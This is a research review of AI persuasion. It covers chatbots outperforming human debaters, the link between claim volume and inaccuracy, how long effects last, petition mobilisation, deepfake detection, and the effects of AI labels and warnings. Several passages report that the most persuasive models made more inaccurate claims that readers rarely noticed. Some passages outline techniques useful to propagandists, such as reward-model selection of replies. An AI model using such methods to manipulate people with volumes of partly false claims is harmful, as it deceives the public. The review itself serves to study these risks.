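| Human persuaders | Background | AI's lead (points) |
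|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 employees of a UK fundraising firm | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had at least reached the semifinals of a major international competition | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after about eight hours with a coaching tool | 4.1 |

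The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for random laypeople. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

Coaching helped little. The tool let debaters practise against the AI, see which of their past conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said at any point. They then wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not significant. (The analysis that tested coaching put AI's lead over the uncoached debaters at 6.0 points, higher than the estimate in the table.)

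Everyone in these experiments was talking to a stranger. A friend, a doctor or a trusted local figure might be more persuasive than a debater. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to keep AI text out of the human messages, so the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers the way a professional operator surely would.

### The quantity of information

AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this difference mattered by limiting some of the AI persuaders to about 55 words after a 92-second wait. With these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

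Participants were randomly assigned to the limited or unlimited AI, so the limits must have caused the 4-point loss. If the AI's lead had come from understanding people better or choosing better arguments, it should have kept at least some of that lead in short messages. The limited AI did not lose people's attention, since its conversations lasted almost exactly as many turns. But it made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unlimited version. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, while ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7.

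The *Science* study had already suggested that supplying information makes AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, as did "deep canvassing", which uses sympathetic listening and personal stories. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Giving the model personal data about the participant added only 0.43 points.

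Model size mattered somewhat more than personal data. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were 1.59 points more persuasive. But two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe are the same size, differed by 3.50 points because OpenAI had refined them differently after training. The more persuasive version also made more claims when told to use information.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Limiting the AI changed the length and speed of its messages along with the number of claims, and nobody has varied the claims while holding the length fixed. The debaters' results don't fully fit this explanation either. Coaching raised their output by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made fewer than five, yet they tied with an AI that made about 12. Per claim, the best humans seem more persuasive than AI, but they lose because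 AI makes many more claims.

The instruction to use information doesn't help every model, either. When Chen and colleagues gave it to newer models in August 2025, it made no difference overall and reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

It is also unclear why making many claims persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little persuasion, that a longer list is more likely to include an argument the listener cares about, or that people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The last explanation would be the most useful to a propagandist, because the claims would hardly need to be good.

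### More claims, lower accuracy

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI fact-checker to check more than 466,000 claims made by the models, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy fell when the models tried to supply more information. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate.

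People who talked to the fact-filled version heard roughly 15 or more accurate claims and about ten inaccurate ones, while the others heard at most about eight accurate claims and two inaccurate ones. The fact-filled version therefore gave people about twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

David Rand, who co-wrote the *Science* and *Nature* studies, told Science News that a model that needs a huge number of facts eventually runs out of good ones. On this account, the errors result from the number of claims and do not themselves persuade. One part of the *Science* study tested this by telling a model to use fabricated information, which made it no more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to show whether large-scale fabrication would work.

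The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, instructions, training and personal data. Such a system would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had started out opposed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

People rarely notice the errors. In the debater experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. A propagandist who uses a chatbot therefore doesn't need to lie, but risks little by lying, at least until someone checks the claims.

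Models may also make more errors when arguing for one side, even if nobody intends it. Lin's team told their models to stay factual, and most claims were accurate. But the models that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. When the researchers stopped a model from using facts, it became far less persuasive.

### How long the effects last

A month after a conversation, between a third and a half of the effect usually remains. After most of a year, little does.

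| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on British policy issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | One month | 36–42% |
| US presidential candidates (Lin and colleagues) | One month | About a third |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on immigration (Chen and colleagues, 2025) | Five weeks | 57% |
| Several models on British policy issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

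In the immigration experiment, a three-minute video of a teacher kept 56% of its effect, almost the same share as the chatbot. That suggests conversation doesn't make a new opinion last any longer than a video.

In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, 2,782 people from the debater and canvasser experiments rated the same issues again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

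Changes in feelings about political opponents may fade faster than changes in opinions on issues. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats talked for five minutes with a chatbot about how Republicans think about environmental policy. A week later, only a slight increase in warmth towards Republicans remained.

These figures all describe the effect of a single conversation. Someone who talks with a chatbot every day might keep the new opinion or move further, but none of these experiments tested repeated conversations on the same issue.

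### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

Persuasion, as political scientists narrowly define it, means changing what someone thinks. Mobilisation means getting someone who already agrees to act. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 support a cause, but only ten of them would sign a petition for it. A conversation that wins over five opponents adds at most five signatures. Another conversation might get 20 more supporters to sign without changing anyone's mind, and an opinion survey would record no effect.

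*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and pig farming. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject.

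The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants also gave the organisations more money, but only about 8 pence on average.

The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. The correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, and neither differed significantly from zero. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the others, including emotional appeals, concrete plans and step-by-step commitments.

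These correlations compare approaches rather than individuals, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. The correlations also rest on only 15 and eight data points, so the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship. And all eight strategies worked fairly well on signatures, which left little variation for opinion change to predict. It is safer to conclude that a campaign can't use an experiment on opinions to learn which approach will get people to act.

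An exploratory analysis suggests why. The effects on opinion were mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the effects on signing were mainly among those who did. Similarly, Lin's chatbots had more effect on a candidate's opponents than on supporters. The petition researchers found that their pattern was not explained by people who already agree having less room to move on an opinion scale.

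In the final debater-and-canvasser experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. A lasting effect matters less for mobilisation than for persuasion, because a donation or signature still counts if the person later loses interest in the cause.

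It is easy to sign a petition or give away part of a small bonus, and the causes were respectable; well-known charities backed several of them. The results may therefore not carry over to a propagandist who wants people to join a protest or stay home on election day.

### Getting people to talk

The main limitation of all this evidence, as Hackenburg's teams acknowledge, is that researchers paid the participants. In the *Science* study, participants could leave after two turns and still collect their fee, but they stayed for an average of seven, which suggests they found the conversations interesting. However, they had already signed up for a paid survey. Someone scrolling through social media has much less reason to spend nine minutes discussing housing policy with a stranger or a bot.

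The *Science* figures give a rough break-even point. If a message moves each reader by 7 points and a conversation moves each participant by 10, the conversation produces more total change only if it attracts more than 70% as many people, which is hard to do outside a paid survey.

Chen and colleagues tried to include the cost of finding an audience in their 2025 simulations, and estimated that chatbots cost $48–74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But they judged traditional methods much easier to scale, because a campaign can buy more advertising but has no equally simple way to get millions of people to talk to a chatbot. Their estimates predate the models that beat campaign ads.

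Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports, including one by Anthropic, that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with members of the public. It is not known how many people reply, how long they stay or whether they change their minds. An operation that replies to people who are already arguing online would avoid part of the problem of recruiting participants, but it would still have to hold their attention.

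Lack of access to the most advanced models is unlikely to be the main obstacle for propagandists. In the *Science* study, researchers used a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for operators to run themselves. They trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would persuade best, and used it to choose the small model's replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as the effect of the GPT-4o version released in August 2024.

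## Do AI-generated images and videos persuade people who take them for real?

In the few direct comparisons so far, realistic AI images and videos have not persuaded people more than text of similar length. One might expect video to persuade more, because viewers who take it for real, as many do, can feel that they saw the event themselves. No article or chatbot can give them that feeling.

### Whether people can tell

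Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, showed 365 Americans a seven-minute educational video about viruses. Some saw the original recording, and others saw versions in which AI had replaced the presenter's face, voice or both. The researchers then asked whether the video had been digitally altered. When both face and voice were synthetic, 54% said yes, 18% said no and 28% didn't know. The share who said yes was 42% when only the face was synthetic and 32% when only the voice was. Of those who saw the original, 14% said yes and 39% didn't know. The experiment took place in 2023 with a tool that produced faces only 256 pixels wide, so current fakes are probably harder to spot.

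Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, showed 292 people in Britain still images that had circulated as disinformation, and similar ones, for ten seconds each. Participants recognised 67% of the less realistic AI images as AI-made, but only 54% of the more realistic ones, and they were slightly less confident about the more realistic ones. The degree of emotion in an image made no significant difference.

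The researchers suggest that unnatural details revealed that the less realistic images were fake, but they didn't ask people which cues they had used. A separate group had rated the images' realism beforehand, based on both whether each one looked like a photograph and whether the event could happen. Viewers may therefore have rejected some images because the content was implausible, without noticing any visual flaw.

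Other studies tested video. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people to judge silent clips of historical, film and nature scenes. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, used silent five-second clips of people speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. They estimate that 118 people took part, mostly students at technical universities. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants judged deepfake videos less accurately than real ones but felt equally confident about both.

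A detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms, since a viewer who called everything fake would catch every fake.

| Study | AI material | AI videos judged fake | Real videos judged fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wegmann and colleagues | Presenter with synthetic face and voice, made with 2023 tools | 54% | 14% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Deepfake videos | 72% | 21% |
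| Sarfraz and colleagues | Clips that Google's Veo 3 generated from text | 43% | 36% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Public speakers, from seven generators released in 2025–26 | 53% | 24% |

Viewers in Shykula and colleagues' study were poor at telling fake clips from real ones, but better than guessing. They correctly identified 52.6% of the fake clips and 76.0% of the real ones, which would make them right about 64% of the time if they saw equal numbers of each. Shykula and colleagues call the 52.6% barely above chance, but someone who was guessing would call real and fake clips fake equally often, and these viewers called fake clips fake more than twice as often as real ones.

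Detection rates behind this average varied widely between generators. Viewers spotted 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 but only 25.2% of those that Lightricks' LTX 2.3 model made by animating a frame of real video. Since viewers also called 24.0% of real clips fake, they apparently could not tell these LTX clips from real footage. In the 2025 study by Sarfraz and colleagues, clips that an earlier Lightricks model made from still images were the easiest to spot, at 79%, which the researchers attribute to recognisable cues in how things moved. The two studies used different subjects, so comparing them doesn't measure progress exactly, but movement may no longer give such clips away.

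People also doubt real footage. Participants in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues mistook about half of the real nature clips for AI. Like most participants in these experiments, they knew to look for fakes, but people scrolling through a feed get no such prompt. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared a fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv.

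### Imagery against text

The preregistered experiment in *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared four ways of presenting a foreign-policy scenario in a survey: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI images, a long text alone and a short text. The researchers expected the video to produce the strongest emotions and the largest shifts in policy preferences, but its effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the long text alone and marginally weaker than those of the text with images. The video and both long texts did better than the short text on every measure except attentiveness.

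Detail therefore seems to have mattered more than the medium, which fits the finding that chatbots persuade more when they supply more information. However, the researchers were testing AI video as a tool for survey experiments, and a video that people encounter as news footage might affect them differently.

Earlier research on video had similar results. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, a study cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that ordinary political video was only slightly more persuasive than text. *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) reviews experiments from 2021 to 2023 in which people found deepfakes of politicians no more credible than written disinformation. People often found genuine videos more credible than deepfakes, but they found high-quality deepfakes as credible as genuine videos.

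AI images have since done no better. *Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) exposed 982 Americans to disinformation about the disappearance of flight MH370 or Russia's invasion of Ukraine, either as text alone, with AI-generated images or with video taken out of context. Disinformation with AI images was no more credible than text alone on either subject. Video was more credible only on Ukraine, and taking existing footage out of context requires no AI.

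The gap may even be moving in favour of text. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium, covering 24 publications and 33,801 participants. Participants in more recent studies found AI-written misinformation more credible than those in earlier studies did, and were more sceptical of visual misinformation. Valenzuela and Herasimenka, who both work with the panel, conclude that people are becoming harder to fool with AI images.

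That is hard to reconcile with the detection results for the newest generators. One possible explanation is that people have become more suspicious of all footage without getting better at recognising fakes. Another is that experiments are often published years after the researchers made their fakes. Wegmann and colleagues, for example, published results in 2026 from videos made in 2023. Either way, credibility ratings don't measure persuasion.

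Bünzli and Eppler (2026), in *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, measured persuasion directly. In the largest of their three experiments, with 1,494 Americans, some participants read an appeal for climate action and others saw the same appeal with a realistic AI image of a flood, wildfire or hurricane. All of them then rated their willingness to make personal sacrifices for the climate on a seven-point scale. Those who took the image for a photograph averaged 4.9, and those who saw only the text averaged 4.8. (People who suspected AI were less willing than either group.)

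Bünzli and Eppler could randomly assign people to see the image, but not to believe it was a photograph. Only 148 people who saw it without an AI label took it for a photograph, and they may have differed from other participants to begin with. With so few people, the experiment could also have missed a small gain. The subject may matter too. Bünzli and Eppler cite an earlier study in which AI images of car-free American cities increased support for sustainable policies.

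### Why images might persuade

One theory is that people tend to believe what they find easy to process. Earlier research found that hard-to-read text and poor audio can make a statement seem less true. Wegmann and colleagues first tested this without AI, by laying a semi-transparent copy of their educational video over the original. Ratings of how easy the video was to process fell from 87 to 57 out of 100, and credibility fell from 6.2 to 5.8 out of 7. In the deepfake experiment, the synthetic face and voice lowered credibility from 6.2 to 5.6, but the ratings for ease of processing hardly changed.

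Ease therefore can't explain the deepfake's loss of credibility, though the measure of ease was crude, a single slider that most people pushed towards one end or the other. Suspicion is a likelier cause, because people who thought the video was altered rated it as less credible (a correlation of −0.40). But finding the video less credible could also have led them to suspect it was altered. Participants learned roughly the same amount from every version.

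According to the "realism heuristic", people trust video because it resembles the real world, so watching it feels like witnessing the event. In an experiment by Hameleers and van der Meer, AI images were no more credible than text, which suggests that they didn't benefit from this mental shortcut. Wegmann and colleagues found that a synthetic face made the presenter seem less vivid. This is weak evidence about the best current fakes, because a face that nobody can tell from a recording may not spoil the feeling of witnessing something the way a slightly wrong one might.

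Emotion has had a more direct test. In the experiment by Bünzli and Eppler, the image increased fear, sadness, guilt and despair by about 1.1 points among people who took it for a photograph, and people who felt these emotions more strongly were more willing to make sacrifices. But the image also made people feel that someone was pressuring them, and such pressure tends to provoke anger and counterarguments. Multiplying the coefficients in the researchers' statistical model along each path gives the size of the two effects:

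through emotion: 1.07 × 0.32 ≈ +0.34 points

through resistance: 0.33 × 0.52 × (−0.68) ≈ −0.12 points

Together, these paths imply a gain of about 0.2 points, more than the 0.1-point difference between the groups' averages. The model may overstate the effect of emotion because the researchers randomised the image but not people's feelings. People who already worry about the climate probably feel more distress at a flooded city and also accept more sacrifices.

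Memory is the least tested explanation of how AI images persuade. People often remember information but forget where it came from, so they might later mistake a fabricated picture for evidence of a real event. Weikmann and colleagues cite older experiments in which doctored photographs, even poor ones, produced false memories, and a 2022 study by Murphy and Flynn, which found that deepfakes can overwrite existing knowledge if their content is plausible. Neither Bünzli and Eppler nor Weikmann's team tested what participants remembered later. Asking people for their views right after they see an image would miss any effect that appears only after they forget where the image came from.

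### Believing a claim and changing an opinion

A viewer may believe that a politician said something without thinking less of her, perhaps because he agrees with it. Weikmann and colleagues measured these two reactions separately in an experiment with 802 Austrians in spring 2023. Everyone saw a Facebook post with a video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One group saw a genuine interview clip about Christianity in Europe, with an accurate caption. The other three groups saw a caption falsely claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine.

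The false caption came with one of three videos. The first was the same genuine clip, and the second combined it with audio of von der Leyen from other interviews. The third was a deepfake, in which a voice imitator said that Christian refugees were particularly welcome and an app matched von der Leyen's lips to the words. The researchers revealed the fabrication only at the end.

| What participants saw | Belief that she favours Christian refugees (1–7) | Rating of her integrity (1–7) |
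|---|---|---|
| Genuine video, accurate caption | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine video, false caption | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Conventionally edited video, false caption | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake, false caption | 4.01 | 3.54 |

The deepfake was the least credible version, roughly a point below the genuine video on a seven-point scale, but it still strengthened the false belief and lowered opinions of von der Leyen. The conventionally edited video strengthened the belief at least as much, but did not significantly lower her integrity rating. So people can accept a damaging claim about a politician without a measurable change in their opinion of her. Integrity ratings did not differ significantly between the deepfake and conventional-edit groups, so these results don't establish that deepfakes harm reputations more than other edits do.

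The false belief was also narrow. Participants became more likely to think von der Leyen favoured Christian refugees, but not that most EU politicians opposed admitting Muslim ones. People with stronger anti-immigration views judged her more harshly after the deepfake. Weikmann and colleagues suggest this was because it showed her supporting Ukrainian refugees. If so, they objected to that support rather than to the discrimination.

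The deepfake's AI-generated content may have contributed only a small part of its effect. A genuine video with a false caption raised the false belief by 0.40 points, compared with 0.54 for the deepfake with the same caption. Neither the 0.40-point increase nor the difference between the two increases was statistically significant. The caption may therefore account for about three-quarters of the deepfake's effect (0.40 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 0.74). No group read the claim without a video, so the experiment didn't measure the caption's effect on its own.

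Other experiments have found that deepfakes damage politicians' reputations. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes one from 2021 with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, appear to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted, even among viewers who realised the videos were fake.

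## Does propaganda still persuade people who know that AI made it?

Propaganda usually still persuades people who know that AI made it. In the most direct experiment on written arguments, an AI label made no measurable difference to how far readers changed their minds. Deepfakes continue to harm the people they depict even after a clear warning. News headlines lose credibility when they carry an AI label, but only by a few percentage points. These findings are about how people respond to the message, including what they think of a politician it attacks, and not about whether they trust whoever posted it.

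### Policy arguments with an AI label

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani et al., 2026) describes a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it, and then rated it again. Few people had strong views on the four policies used, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote the messages with instructions to rely on evidence and expert endorsement, and the researchers corrected its factual errors by hand. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same text, but some were told that an "expert AI model" had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some nothing about the author.

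Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose 0.11 points more among readers who saw the AI label than among those who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), and 1.04 points less than among those who saw the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). Neither difference was significant. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate readers found the message or whether they would share it.

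Of the readers shown the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so few had overlooked it. Without a label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. The unlabelled group is the right comparison for judging a labelling rule, because human writing would normally carry no label. But it is a poor comparison for measuring how knowing that AI wrote a message affects readers, because almost a third of that group already suspected AI.

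The contrast is sharper between the AI and human labels, where the AI label may slightly reduce persuasion. When the researchers excluded people who disbelieved their label, the gap grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants were about 3 points less persuaded under the AI label than under the human one.

The confidence interval shows how large an effect the experiment could have missed. At worst, the AI label cost 1.73 points compared with no label:

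1.73 ÷ 9.74 ≈ 18% of the message's effect.

The study could therefore have missed a label that removed a tenth of the effect, but not one that removed half. The phrase "expert AI model" may have made the messages more persuasive, though, since it is more flattering than the notice a platform would attach. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not apply to plainer labels. They also expect a larger penalty for messages that imitate a human voice than for factual ones like theirs.

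Other research on arguments is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier research in which ratings of political content didn't reliably match its effect on attitudes. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, reports that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. It also describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. The conversations weakened belief in the theories, more so when participants thought they were talking to a human. Gallegos and colleagues cite a similar experiment that found no significant difference.

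Even when people find a message less persuasive because they know AI made it, much of its effect remains. For instance, Lin's chatbots persuaded voters who knew they were talking with AI.

### News headlines with an AI label

News headlines fare slightly worse. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments, one with 1,976 Americans in 2023 and one with about 3,000 Americans and Britons in 2024. Participants saw true and false headlines, some from news outlets or fact-checking sites and some rewritten by ChatGPT. They rated how accurate the headlines were or how likely they were to share them.

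In the first experiment, the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered these ratings by 2.66 percentage points overall, while a label saying that the headline was false lowered them by 9.33 points. The AI label lowered perceived accuracy alone by 3.66 points in the first experiment and 2 points in the second. Its effect on willingness to share was smaller and, for AI-written headlines, not significant on its own.

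In Altay and Gilardi's experiments, labeling headlines as AI-generated lowered their accuracy ratings about as much when humans had written them, so it matters little that the version of ChatGPT used is long out of date. Without labels, people rated the AI versions slightly more accurate than the originals, by 0.23 points on a six-point scale. The label lowered ratings of AI headlines by 0.21 points in the first experiment, roughly cancelling that advantage.

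The second experiment tested why the label had this effect. Some participants read that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had only polished it. Others read that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, or that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label reduced ratings only when participants read the last definition or none. People apparently doubt labelled articles because they assume no journalist was involved.

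Later experiments have mostly found a similar loss of belief. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) found that labels reduced belief in AI-generated content but had little effect on whether people said they would engage with it. In an experiment described by The Debrief, disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. Altay and Gilardi had found a loss of belief in both true and false headlines, so it is too early to treat the increase for misinformation as a general pattern.

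### Why a label hurts headlines more than arguments

The most likely explanation is that readers can weigh an argument themselves but can't check a report of something that happened elsewhere. A case for paying college athletes gives reasons, which are as good or bad whoever wrote them. With a headline about a strike in Hollywood, readers have almost nothing to judge except whether the people reporting it are likely to know. Altay and Gilardi's second experiment supports this explanation, because the label did no measurable harm once readers knew from its definition that a journalist was involved. So does an earlier study by Toff and Simon, which Altay and Gilardi cite. Readers in that study found news articles labelled as AI-generated less trustworthy, but the effect was much smaller if they also saw a list of the sources.

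For *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 3,861 British adults, drawn at random from postal addresses, an article about universal basic income in the style of a BBC News page. Half saw a version that ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. The experiment, run in mid-2024, found that the notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. Support for the policy fell by only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant.

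Every participant read an article, so the study can't show whether the articles changed anyone's support. If they didn't, there was no effect for the label to weaken. The result therefore doesn't establish that people can doubt an article and still be persuaded by it. The label also came at the end, after readers had taken in the argument. Gallegos and colleagues avoided the first problem by measuring support before and after the message.

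The AI label may lower perceived accuracy partly because people are unfamiliar with AI in the news. Wang and colleagues first told a random half of their participants what generative AI was and that news media had begun to use it. In that half, the label lowered perceived accuracy only about a third as much as in the other half. If unfamiliarity is part of the cause, the effect should shrink as people get used to AI in the news.

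None of these experiments gave the same readers both an argument and a bare factual claim. They also differ in wording, topic and outcome. The headline penalty was only 2 to 4 points, and Gallegos's team might have missed a penalty of that size in its accuracy ratings.

### Deepfakes with a warning

A deepfake contains no argument to weigh, so a viewer who learns that the event never happened should disregard the video entirely. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether viewers do this.

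In the first two experiments, Americans watched what looked like a secret recording of John Carter, an invented local official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The researchers had filmed one actor and swapped in another's face. In the third, British participants watched an AI-generated video of an invented vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Some viewers first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", and others read a general warning that deepfakes exist. A control group in the first two experiments saw a real recording in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession.

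The table gives the share of participants who judged the person guilty and gave the video's content as a reason.

| Experiment | Confession inaudible | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, general warning | Deepfake, specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, 2022 (175 people) | 12.0% | n/a | n/a | 53.3% |
| Bribe, 2023 (275 people) | 10.4% | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Eating meat, 2024 (223 people) | n/a | 87.5% | n/a | 56.0% |

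The 2023 experiment allows an estimate of how much of the deepfake's effect survived the specific warning:

(47.1 − 10.4) ÷ (86.5 − 10.4) ≈ 48%.

The share is lower when measured by average ratings of guilt on a scale from −3 to 3. The deepfake raised these ratings by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with one, so 37% of the effect survived. These figures are rough because each group had fewer than 40 people, but the warning clearly reduced the effect without eliminating it. In the 2022 experiment, warned viewers also thought Carter was less fit for public office than the control group did.

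Some of the warned viewers may have disbelieved the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who agreed that the video was a deepfake. Between 45% and 54% of them still relied on it to find the person guilty, though this group included people who had answered only "maybe yes" when asked if the video was fake. When those who recognised the deepfake in the third experiment explained how they knew, 80% pointed to something in the video, such as a visual flaw, and 20% mentioned the warning.

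The invented setting is a more serious problem. Participants were judging a fictional man from a fictional deepfake, and some may have treated his crime as real within the story, as they would a film character's. Clark and Lewandowsky saw no sign of this in participants' written explanations, but they could not rule it out.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found the same result with much larger samples in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. In each of two experiments, 1,250 British participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched an AI-generated witness name a local politician as the driver. Viewers who had read that the video was probably a deepfake still thought the politician more likely to be guilty than people who saw no video did. In the second experiment, some were also told that the witness was a publicity seeker with fraud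 convictions. Together, the warning and the attack on her character only halved the video's effect, compared with its effect on an unwarned group who were told she was a respected doctor. The case was again fictional, and the warning said only that the content was "likely to be false", so some remaining suspicion was reasonable.

### Damage to real politicians

The Pelosi deepfake showed a real person about whom viewers already had opinions. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also tested a Dutch deepfake in which Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extreme anti-immigrant speech. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that participants in both countries found the deepfakes far less believable than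 genuine speeches, yet their opinions of Pelosi and Buma fell.

The researchers surveyed participants three times within a week, and the damage had largely faded by the last survey. American participants who saw the video twice thought even less of Pelosi, although the second viewing didn't make the claims more believable. Participants' views on the issues didn't change, and seeing Pelosi appear to support the Capitol riot didn't lead anyone to support it.

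Reading a point-by-point fact-check straight after the video made some participants even less likely to think the video was real, but it didn't repair the politicians' reputations. Other participants read general advice on spotting false news before the video, which did almost nothing.

A week is short, and participants in an experiment see the video only when researchers show it to them. In a campaign, an opponent could keep circulating it, and the American result suggests that repetition would add to the damage, but the targets could also respond. The fakes were also extreme, had small visual flaws, and used voice actors for the sound. A subtler fake might fool more people, but it would then no longer test the effect of a known fake.

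### Continued influence, fair comment or lingering doubt

Psychologists have long known that people keep using information after they learn it is false, a pattern called the continued influence effect. Clark and Lewandowsky cite research showing that evidence can sway jurors even after a judge tells them to disregard it. Spearing and colleagues describe one theory of why this happens, in which people build a mental model of how an event happened. On this theory, a correction removes a piece of the model, and if nothing replaces it, people fall back on the discredited piece.

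This theory fits the hit-and-run experiments well. Somebody had driven into the victim, the accused politician was the only suspect named, and the warning did not suggest anyone else. Spearing's team did not name a different driver to see whether suspicion of the politician disappeared, which would have been a good test. The theory fits the bribery video less well, because if Carter's confession is fake, there is no known bribe left to explain.

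That explanation fits the results for real politicians worst. There, too, no event needed explaining, and fact-checks reduced belief in the video but did not restore the politician's rating. This is more surprising because, as Spearing and colleagues note, corrections often repair impressions of a person.

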